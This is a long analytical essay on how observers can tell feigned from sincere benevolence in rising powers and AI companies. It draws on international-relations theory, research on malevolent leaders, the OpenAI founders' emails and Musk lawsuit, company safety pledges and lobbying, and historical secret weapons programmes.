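A rising state that is still weak has to cooperate with stronger ones whether or not it shares their aims, so its cooperation is a poor guide to what it will do once it is strong. A hostile rising state also has a reason to pretend to share those aims, because, as Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), acting too early could provoke the declining state into stopping its rise. Yoder thinks this explains why American observers found it so hard to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China had done little to challenge the existing order, but even a China that meant to overturn it would have cooperated then, since cooperation kept its economy growing and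 helped it avoid containment.

An AI company faces constraints of this kind while it depends on researchers who could resign, investors who could refuse the next round of funding, and a government that could cut off its chips. If its systems one day do most of the research and earn enough to pay for themselves, the researchers and investors will lose much of their leverage over it. A company that treated its staff and the public well before then may continue to do so, but it built that record when behaving badly would have put its staff, funding and chips at risk.

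Cooperation still has some value as evidence. Yoder notes that in formal models, signals between states with compatible aims remain informative enough to prevent full-scale preventive war, although some damaging rivalry often remains. The target of a pretence can even benefit from it. In *Bad-faith cooperation*, Spaniel and Poznansky (2020) model an antagonist who cooperates at first so that its target won't take countermeasures. A target who cares mainly about the near future does better overall than if it had known the truth from the start, because it benefits from the good behaviour while it lasts. A regulator with a two-year term might be content with this outcome, but it is a bad one for anyone worried about a permanent loss of power.

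*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (Haynes and Yoder, 2024) finds a tension between inducing cooperation in the short term and building trust in the long term. If an audience rewards every cooperative act generously, insincere actors have a strong incentive to copy sincere ones, so their cooperation reveals less about their intentions. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) shows that a declining state can weaken this incentive through limited containment short of war. A hostile rising state has less to gain by pretending to be benign if it will meet some opposition whatever it does. The drawback is that a benign rising state meets the same opposition.

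### Why sincere actors may not stand out

Yoder argues that the actions a sincere actor could take to distinguish itself from a pretender often hurt the sincere actor as well. A state can show that it has no plans to attack by cutting its army, but this makes it easier for a third country to attack it. The political scientists Evan Montgomery and Sebastian Rosato had made this objection to earlier, more hopeful accounts of reassurance.

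Suppose a developer could give an outside inspector the power to halt its training runs. A sincere developer would lose 20 by doing this, because a less careful competitor might overtake it during a halt. An insincere one would lose 50, because the inspector would probably stop what it is planning. If the trust gained were worth between 20 and 50, only the sincere developer would accept the inspector. But if it is worth only 15, neither will, and the insincere developer only has to match whatever weaker gesture the sincere one makes.

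Threats don't have this problem to the same degree. A leader who means his public vow to fight loses nothing by making it, since he will never have to back down. Promises of restraint are harder to make credible this way, because the public at home may not mind if a leader breaks one. Yoder cites experiments in which people punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for abandoning threats, or didn't punish broken assurances at all. Investors might react similarly if a company dropped a costly restriction on its own research. But companies can sign contracts that a court will enforce, whereas a great power usually has no court above it.

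Even uncooperative behaviour can be hard to interpret. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept high tariffs while Britain paid to maintain an open world economy. The British could not easily tell whether the Americans opposed that economy or were happy to let someone else pay for it. Similarly, a developer that contributes nothing to shared safety research may be hostile to the public interest, or may expect richer companies to do the work anyway.

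An actor can exploit this ambiguity by giving a harmless reason for what it does. Nazi Germany told other powers in the 1930s that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Kyle Haynes, whose formal work Yoder cites, has shown that reassurance becomes harder when observers know neither what a state wants nor which issues it cares about most. A company that fights a disclosure law may say, perhaps truthfully, that it is protecting small firms from paperwork, but a company that wanted to hide its progress could give the same reason.

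### Leaders who hide what they are like

These models take it for granted that some actors have hostile aims, and leave open what sort of person would spend years pretending otherwise. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, look for an answer in personality. They are concerned with people who have very high levels of at least some "dark tetrad" traits:

- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for gain
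- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance
- psychopathy, which involves callousness and a lack of guilt
- sadism, or pleasure in other people's suffering

Everyone has these traits to some degree, and Althaus and Baumann suggest that people with more of them might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. They worry about what such a person could do with transformative AI, including making his own rule permanent.

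Althaus and Baumann's case that the worst people stay hidden begins with how psychologists find malevolent people. Doctors usually make a formal diagnosis only after someone has got into serious trouble, and most studies of psychopaths use prisoners, so both can miss a callous person with good self-control. A widely used psychopathy checklist also gives points for impulsiveness, although Althaus and Baumann think someone who is cold and manipulative but not impulsive is probably more dangerous. *Reimagining malevolence*, a later essay, similarly argues that existing measures pick out the people whose harm is most obvious, who may not be those who do the most harm.

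According to Althaus and Baumann, the most dangerous people know they must avoid exposure and have the charm and intelligence to do so. Such people may deliberately display a character opposite to their own. Citing the historian Frank Dikötter, Althaus and Baumann write that many dictators did this by presenting themselves as selfless visionaries who worked tirelessly for the greater good. Questionnaires and interviews are of little use against someone willing to lie. Asking former colleagues is better, but that person may have charmed or bribed them too.

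They support this with a list of people who badly misjudged dictators. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler's sincerity for far too long. His successor, Winston Churchill, said that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. US president Harry Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. George Bernard Shaw, Jean-Paul Sartre and many other intellectuals praised authoritarian leaders.

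These examples are good evidence that clever people misjudge dictators, but weaker evidence that the dictators hid their characters well. Hitler had published his hatred of Jews and his plans for conquest in the east in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, so anyone he fooled had not believed what he had already written. Althaus and Baumann point out that many people did suspect Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and that ideology and patriotism distort how people judge leaders.

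They also acknowledge that the personality of someone long dead is hard to assess and that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm, and they call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and extremism "fairly weak". The claim that the most dangerous people are the best at hiding is plausible, but an investigator who finds nothing can't tell whether someone is hiding dark traits well or is an ordinary decent person. The claim gives some reason to limit the power of everyone who might control transformative AI, but no reason to think worse of a particular founder because he seems kind.

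*What is malevolence?*, another later essay on the subject, stresses that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions. A narcissist who announces that he will save the world may therefore be sincere.

### Explanations that need no pretence

A powerful actor that professes a public aim and then behaves selfishly may have been feigning benevolence, though there are other possible explanations. If it was feigning, we would expect its private statements to contradict its public ones from the start. We would also expect it to spend money on the public aim only where people will notice, and to lose interest in any audience that can no longer cause it trouble.

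Leaders who have deceived themselves would behave differently from those who are pretending. They say the same things in private as in public, and are probably hurt when others doubt them. They also avoid finding out that they are wrong, so they would rather nobody wrote a report on the project's dangers. A pretender will want honest reports that few people see, because he needs to know how dangerous the project is in order to hide the danger. Althaus and Baumann think that malevolent people often hold beliefs that justify their own behaviour, such as a sense of entitlement, so the same leader can deceive both himself and others.

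If an actor's aims changed as its power grew, its early private papers should match its early promises, and it may have made real sacrifices for them. Contradictions should appear only later, perhaps after a breakthrough or a change of directors. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that power tends to corrupt. But the timing of a change in behaviour doesn't show whether the actor's aims changed, because in Yoder's account a hostile rising power whose aims stayed the same will also turn uncooperative as it grows stronger.

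Under institutional pressure, the people in charge would like to keep their promises but expect to lose their investors, or the race, if they do. In that case, companies in the same position should behave alike whoever runs them, and replacing a chief executive should change little. Their conduct should also improve when the pressure eases, for example because a competitor has dropped out, whereas a pretender's should get worse because it needs less goodwill. Institutions rarely explain everything, however. Althaus and Baumann point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm.

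Someone who sincerely wants to benefit the public but also badly wants to win is the hardest to tell from a pretender. Whenever the two aims visibly conflict, such a person may well choose to win. The difference should show in decisions that don't affect the race and that nobody expects to become public, such as whether to fund an unglamorous safety test or give away a medicine without publicity. The sincere competitor will often do these things, which a pretender has no reason to do. The sincere competitor might also step aside for a rival who was clearly more careful, though we can't count on it.

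A broken promise fits every one of these explanations. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that a company is feigning at 20%, and the company then drops a safety commitment once it takes the lead. If a feigning company would do this 90% of the time, and a company described by one of the other explanations 80% of the time, the observer should raise that estimate only to about 22%.

An internal memo from the week of the original promise, describing the commitment as only for show, would be far more informative. Suppose a thorough search would find such a memo in 30% of cases of feigning and 1% of other cases. Finding one would raise the observer's estimate of the probability of feigning from 20% to about 88%. Finding none would lower it only to 15%, since a careful pretender may never have written one.

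## What do the records of AI companies show about stated and private aims?

Outsiders rarely see what a company's founders wrote to each other while making their promises. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the main exception, because one founder sued the others. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, left in 2018 and sued in early 2024. OpenAI responded by publishing old emails, and Musk's lawyers obtained many more papers through the court. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the two sides had put hundreds of pages of private messages and notes into evidence by the end of the trial in May 2026.

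The five most important people in these papers are Musk; Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive; Greg Brockman, now its president; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led its research; and Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others.

### The plan to become less open

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever emailed his co-founders about an article on the dangers of openness. He warned that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. The "open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share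 the science", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange in March 2024, in its first public reply to the lawsuit, to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a promise to give away AGI. The quotation in the body of the post stops just before a parenthesis that describes sharing everything as "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". UPI (2024) quoted those words from the copies of the emails that OpenAI released.

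The email describes a safety plan, but its parenthesis adds a self-interested reason for being open in the meantime. A researcher who joined in 2016 because he believed in open science might have chosen differently if he had known that the founders expected to stop being open. If they kept the plan from recruits for that reason, this was strategic concealment, but the email doesn't show what they told recruits. OpenAI also disclosed the plan fairly soon, stating in its April 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing.

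The exchange is poor evidence of feigned benevolence, because Sutskever gave the same aim in private that OpenAI gave in public, that everyone should benefit. Mixed motives explain the exchange better. Musk's position is also awkward. Fortune (2024) reported his lawsuit's description of OpenAI as a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft alongside his earlier agreement to less openness. These positions don't flatly contradict each other, since someone can accept secrecy for safety and still object to secrecy that mainly benefits one large investor.

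The same correspondence contains a plainer case of managing appearances. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce a $1 billion commitment "to avoid sounding hopeless", and said he would cover whatever others didn't. According to OpenAI, the non-profit went on to raise less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together about a seventh of the announced sum. Musk may have meant his offer, so the announcement need not have been a lie. But it made the new organisation look much richer than it was, the kind of exaggeration Fearon expected from states that want to be taken seriously.

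### The dispute over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing. In a second post, from December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the emails that followed. Sutskever wrote in July that with enough funding they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Brockman then proposed three stages: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making both AI and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unknown date. OpenAI still presented itself publicly as a non-profit. This looks like ordinary secrecy, since few organisations announce a restructuring while their founders are still arguing about it.

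OpenAI's founders were arguing, mainly about Musk, who wanted to be chief executive and, according to Zilis, was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of the shares. In an email of 13 September, he asked for the right to appoint four directors, while the other founders would have three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or 16 people and leave him with about a quarter of the influence. OpenAI's commentary quotes him on initial control but leaves out that this would change quickly, though the full email appears underneath.

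The proposal's details still gave the others a reason to worry. Musk wanted each new director to need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so his four appointees could have blocked every newcomer, and his control would have changed quickly only if he had allowed it.

A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk had said he didn't want such control. They feared he would keep it when the time came "despite current intent to the contrary", so they were predicting that his aims would change rather than accusing him of lying.

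They were less sure about Altman. They wrote that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it related to his political goals. They also admitted that they hadn't pressed Musk about control earlier because they had been influenced by the prospect of a financial return within two or three years. After almost two years of talking to one another, these colleagues still couldn't work out what the others wanted.

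Musk ended the talks nine minutes later, according to the timestamps. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. Two days later, Zilis recorded that Altman admitted he had lost a lot of Brockman's and Sutskever's trust, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

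OpenAI says it turned Musk down because control by one person would have gone against its mission. The "Honest Thoughts" email supports this, and its writers did not expect the public to read it. But they were also bargaining over who would run the company, and a principle against dictatorship was a useful argument for people who didn't want Musk in charge. The confession about money is more persuasive because it reflected poorly on them. OpenAI also claims that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI, but these claims come from his opponents' recollections.

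### What Brockman wrote to himself

Brockman's journal is more useful than the emails because he was not trying to persuade anyone. In November 2017 he and Sutskever were considering whether to "commit" to the non-profit on Musk's conditions, which included two more board seats for Musk and a promise not to leave for some time. Brockman wrote that they truly wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. He decided they couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. He thought converting the organisation without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

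Musk's lawyers presented these lines as proof of a secret plan. OpenAI replied with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). It says Brockman was thinking through an offer that he and Sutskever later declined because accepting it and then creating a for-profit would have been deceptive. It also says that Musk and his staff already knew what the two preferred, and that no one told Musk they had accepted. The longer extracts help OpenAI's case, since they include a list of options on which a well-funded non-profit comes second and a remark that Sutskever felt it would be wrong to push Musk out. But they also include the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out".

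On this evidence, Brockman wanted to avoid telling a direct lie and knew that his silence might mislead. In Bacon's terms this is secrecy, or at worst dissimulation, and it concerned a business partner. The journal does not show that Brockman scorned the public mission. If he had, he would have had little reason to worry privately about stealing a charity.

His email to Musk of 31 January 2018 is harder to interpret. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote, and to keep it OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" seen at other institutions, and "be perceived as" a place that provides a public good. Twelve weeks earlier he had preferred a for-profit, but OpenAI says it had since decided to try raising money as a non-profit first. On a call in September 2017, Musk had said that in moving away from the non-profit they must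 "tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

Both men therefore saw a good reputation as an asset, as founders would whether or not they were sincere. Brockman's email also says that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He may well have believed it, but he was writing to a major donor who feared that outcome.

### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI did create a for-profit arm, in March 2019. The non-profit governed it, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above investors' caps would go to the non-profit. In October 2025, after months of negotiation with California's attorney general, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) calls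 the negotiation tense. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and owned roughly a quarter of it at the time of the change. OpenAI valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion in January 2026. Investors now hold ordinary shares, with no cap on what they can earn.

The loss of the cap matters most if OpenAI is extremely successful. Under the old terms, nearly all the profit from such success would have gone to the non-profit, whereas now about three-quarters would go to other shareholders. Altman said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but made less sense now that there were many. His critics can reply that the company gave up the cap as it became more likely to limit what investors received.

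These changes fit institutional pressure and mixed motives better than a plan to deceive. The emails show that by 2017 the founders, including Musk, believed donations couldn't pay for the computers. They also show that people who expected to own shares reached this conclusion, and the sums involved since then have been enormous. The formal mission has survived both restructurings, but that doesn't help a donor who relied in 2015 on OpenAI's claim to be free of any need for financial return.

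### What the court decided

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, unwind the restructuring, and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its own non-profit. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion and called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026, she found the evidence unclear but let the case go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

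Musk then dropped his fraud claims a few days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. This removed the question that matters most here, whether the founders intended to keep their promises when they made them. Musk would have had to show that they didn't to prove fraud by false promise. The claims he kept, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, could have succeeded even if every founder had been sincere.

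The jury didn't decide those either. On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes, its nine members found that Musk had sued too late. The limits were three years for the trust claim and two for the enrichment claim, and the jurors found he had known of the conduct as early as 2021. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it. Under the verdict form, jurors who found a claim out of time were not to consider whether OpenAI had broken its obligations, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary.

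The verdict was about a deadline, so it did not establish what either side said about the other. OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said Altman and Brockman had without question stolen a charity, and the only question was when.

Musk has said he will appeal. When Mondaq's commentary appeared, he had not filed a notice of appeal, and the judge had not issued the separate final judgment he had requested so that he could appeal immediately. She has sent the remaining claims, which mainly concern competition, to a mediator. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas under antitrust law, and a jury trial is set for 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). Neither case is likely to establish what OpenAI's founders intended in 2015.

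### Support for regulation, and lobbying against it

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article for TIME, reported on a paper the company had sent to European officials in September 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI argued that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament later approved dropped earlier wording that would have treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction.

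OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its views, and that both the draft law and its own public statements had developed since. The dates partly support this, because the company sent its paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, so he could have changed his mind. The two positions are also compatible, because a company can want strict licences for powerful future models and light duties for what it sells today. That combination is convenient for the company, which suggests mixed motives. Altman also objected to the European law openly. In May 2023 he told reporters that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply, though he soon withdrew the remark.

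A better test is how a company responds when a legislature proposes rules like those it has asked for. In 2024 a Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed it in an open letter, saying that the federal government should make such rules. In May 2025 Altman told senators at a public hearing that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous, which is close to the opposite of what he had proposed two years earlier.

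Other companies have taken different positions, also mostly in the open:

- Anthropic, which people who had left OpenAI founded in 2021, asked for changes to weaken SB 1047's enforcement and then gave it lukewarm approval. In 2025 it endorsed a narrower successor, SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation.
- Meta set up political committees in 2025 to back state candidates who favour light regulation. It had never claimed to want strict rules.
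- Brockman was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that has campaigned against a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. OpenAI described his giving as personal.

Brockman's donations show why a gap between a company's position and its conduct can be hard to establish. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, the same month several company heads publicly favoured slower development. If a company's president funds a campaign against a safety law while the company publicly supports regulation, the company may be acting through him or may simply employ someone who disagrees with it. An outsider would need internal messages to find out. TIME could compare OpenAI's words with its lobbying in 2023 because European law let a journalist request the Commission's documents. Most conversations between companies and legislators leave no comparable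 documents.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic presents itself as the developer most concerned with safety. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training or delay releasing more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the old rule with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

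Anthropic explained that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It added that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, that governments had grown less interested in regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, took the change as further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

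The broken pledge alone is weak evidence of deception. A harsher critic could say that it helped Anthropic recruit idealistic researchers and win officials' trust, and that the company dropped it just as it might have become a burden. But a sincere company under pressure might have done the same. The policy's earlier wording is slight evidence against deception. From October 2024, it openly stated that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, so anyone who read it closely knew that the promise depended on what others did.

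Several developers with different leaders have loosened their commitments in similar ways, which suggests institutional pressure. In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, and two of its executives cited global competition for AI leadership. Two months later OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Both companies acted in public and gave similar reasons. The pressure doesn't make those reasons good, because each company is part of the competition that the other cites.

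### Musk's own company

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI, provides a close comparison because he has made such definite accusations against OpenAI. He objects that it became closed and gave up its public purpose for profit. Yet xAI itself began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had ended that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported in August 2025. That was within about ten weeks of Musk's first lawsuit. xAI made no announcement, and the change became widely known only when journalists looked at state records.

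xAI has also gone to court to stop a Californian law that requires developers to disclose what data they train their models on. A district judge refused to suspend the law, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. xAI argues that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. This is the usual defence of ordinary secrecy, and OpenAI could make it too.

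Evidence from the trial further complicates Musk's account of himself as the defender of a charity. He had exchanged texts with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about possibly buying OpenAI jointly, and he had bid $97.4 billion for it. If he only wanted to protect the non-profit, it is odd that he tried to buy what he said its leaders had stolen. But he also asked that any money recovered go to OpenAI's non-profit, which someone interested only in payment would not do. He may sincerely think that OpenAI betrayed its purpose while also wanting to weaken or own a competitor. The documents don't support a firmer conclusion, and his motives are no clearer from them than those of the people he sued.

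### Ambitions announced in advance

AI companies openly declare major ambitions, which a search for hidden ones can easily overlook. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence. Zuckerberg said that July that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would build it for everyone. Sutskever left OpenAI and named his new company Safe Superintelligence. Infobae reports that Musk's AI business now appears in the Texas lawsuit as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

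Many critics suspect these companies of claiming too much. In *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna (2025) argue that grand predictions about AI, including predictions of doom, serve to sell products and attract investment. The suspicion is reasonable, since investors pay for expected growth, and the $1 billion funding announcement of 2015 shows that OpenAI's founders were willing to inflate a number to be taken seriously.

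OpenAI's early emails count against the stronger claim that its leaders didn't believe their own predictions. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that within three years robotics "should be completely solved" and AI should prove a long-standing theorem. He thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if the algorithm was right. He also expected convincing chatbots, which did arrive, but later than he expected. In the same update, he promised a complete solution by the end of August to adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), a problem researchers were still struggling with years later. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

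These predictions were at least as bold as anything the company said in public, and several were badly wrong. Some of this was salesmanship, since Musk was paying many of the bills. But Sutskever also listed important ideas that were still missing, which a salesman might have left out. The founders were most likely sincere but overconfident. Outsiders who dismiss such claims as marketing may misjudge what the companies will do, because people who believe they are about to build AGI will spend and compete accordingly, even if they are wrong.

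### Whose papers become public

Almost everything known about private aims in the AI industry comes from one company, OpenAI. Its records became public because its founders quarrelled, one of them could afford years of litigation, and Brockman kept a journal. Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developers have released no comparable set of their founders' papers about AGI, but this is not evidence that their intentions are better than OpenAI's.

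The founders' quarrel also makes OpenAI's emails an unrepresentative sample. Founders who distrust one another write more about each other's motives and are more likely to end up in court. If such suspicion is rarer at companies whose founders get along, the emails will make the industry look more treacherous than it is. But a company whose leaders all agreed to mislead the public would have no wronged insider to sue, so the worst cases of faked good intentions might be the least likely to come out.

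Even the published documents reached readers through people with an interest in the result. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. But in the fuller call notes that OpenAI printed, he was discussing how to turn the non-profit into a company with a philanthropic purpose. OpenAI cut the line about recruitment from the body of its post. In both cases the other side, or a reporter with the full text, could correct the impression, which is an advantage of litigation over leaks. But many of the emails OpenAI published are partly blacked out, and readers can't tell what those passages say.

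Company records also leave out what executives chose not to write down. In December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, Altman emailed Musk an update and offered to talk about fundraising and hardware. He wrote that he would "prefer not to put either of those in email" and suggested that they speak the next time Musk was at the office. The emails that lawyers later collected therefore don't show what he meant to say. He may only have been protecting commercial plans, as any executive would.

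## How well have states hidden strategic programmes, and do they hide AI aims now?

Musk's lawyers forced OpenAI to hand over private papers, but outsiders can't do the same to a government. Governments classify their records and imprison people who leak them. Historians still know a good deal about how some governments hid their most important programmes, because archives eventually open, scientists defect, and a defeated state may have to admit inspectors.

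### Four programmes that came to light

The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq each hid a whole project. India hid its preparations for a nuclear test, then announced the test and described it as peaceful.

| Programme | What the state hid | Cover story | Who knew | How long it lasted | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States) | Work on an atomic bomb | An army engineering district with a dull name, whose plants made unspecified war materials | The president, a few officials and generals, senior scientists, a few leaders of Congress from 1944, and Soviet intelligence | About 3 years, 1942–45 | President Truman announced it after the bombing of Hiroshima |
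| Soviet biological weapons | Weapons that the country had agreed to ban in the 1972 convention | Biopreparat, a civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines | Senior party and military leaders and the programme's managers; many staff knew only the civilian story | About 20 years after the convention | A laboratory director defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 |
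| India's 1974 nuclear test | The preparations, and the device's military value | Research into peaceful uses of explosions, such as mining | Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, a few advisers and perhaps 75 scientists and engineers | Under 2 years for the preparations, over 20 for the peaceful explanation | India announced the test at once; the scientist who had led the team called it a bomb in 1997 |
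| Iraq's nuclear programme | Enrichment of uranium for a bomb | Civilian research under international inspection, with a code name that suggested petrochemicals | Saddam Hussein's inner circle, and thousands of staff who each knew a part | About 10 years, 1981–91 | Inspectors found it after the Gulf War, with help from a defector |

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, but its managers told most workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs. Congress approved the money under vague headings. In 1943 a Senate committee led by Harry Truman asked about the project's plants, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to stop. Truman agreed, and did not learn what they were for until April 1945, when he became president.

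The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked well on people who trusted the government but badly on Soviet intelligence, which had several informants inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in a library that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the missing authors were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

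The Soviet biological programme was harder to recognise from outside because much of its equipment could also make vaccines, and the 1972 convention provided for no inspections. The programme continued even after anthrax from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and nobody could settle the matter until researchers visited the city in the 1990s. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. He toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of it.

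India's case is probably the closest to AI, because the dispute was about purpose. India made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Its claim that the 1974 test was peaceful had some basis, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosions for digging and extracting gas, and a device that moves earth is physically much the same as a bomb. India could describe the test fairly accurately and still mislead people about its military value. It is less clear whether Indira Gandhi wanted a weapon at the time. India did not test again until 1998, which suggests that the government was not rushing to build an arsenal, though it may have wanted to keep the option.

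Iraq hid some of its nuclear work at a site that inspectors already visited. The inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings. Iraq also used an electromagnetic enrichment method from the Manhattan Project that Western analysts considered obsolete and were not looking for. Just before the Gulf War, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

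A programme that nobody ever discovered can't appear in a table like this. South Africa came close to having one. It built six nuclear bombs, took them apart, and disclosed this in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected the programme since the 1970s, but they might never have learned how many bombs there had been if the country's president had said nothing. We therefore can't use the table to work out how often concealment succeeds, and any estimate of how long secrets last based on it would probably be too low.

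### Three programmes that people imagined or exaggerated

Fear of a German atomic bomb began with good evidence. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Germany had some of the best physicists in the world, and it stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Scientists who had fled Hitler knew their former colleagues' ability and assumed they would progress quickly. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war, and the project stayed small. The Allies became confident of this only in November 1944, when a scientific intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg.

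Fear of a German bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, but evidence that the Germans had given up did not stop it. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience after learning this. A false alarm can start a programme that continues after the error is corrected, because by then the programme has staff, factories and other uses.

During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American analysts could not see most of the places where missiles might be, so they estimated how many Soviet factories could build. In 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 by the early 1960s. In September 1961, after satellites had begun to photograph the country,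 they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. The true figure may have been as low as four.

John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap, and his administration deployed far more missiles than the Soviet Union had. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, conceded in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet bluff also hurt the Soviet Union by provoking an American build-up that left it well behind. Many historians give this as one reason why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

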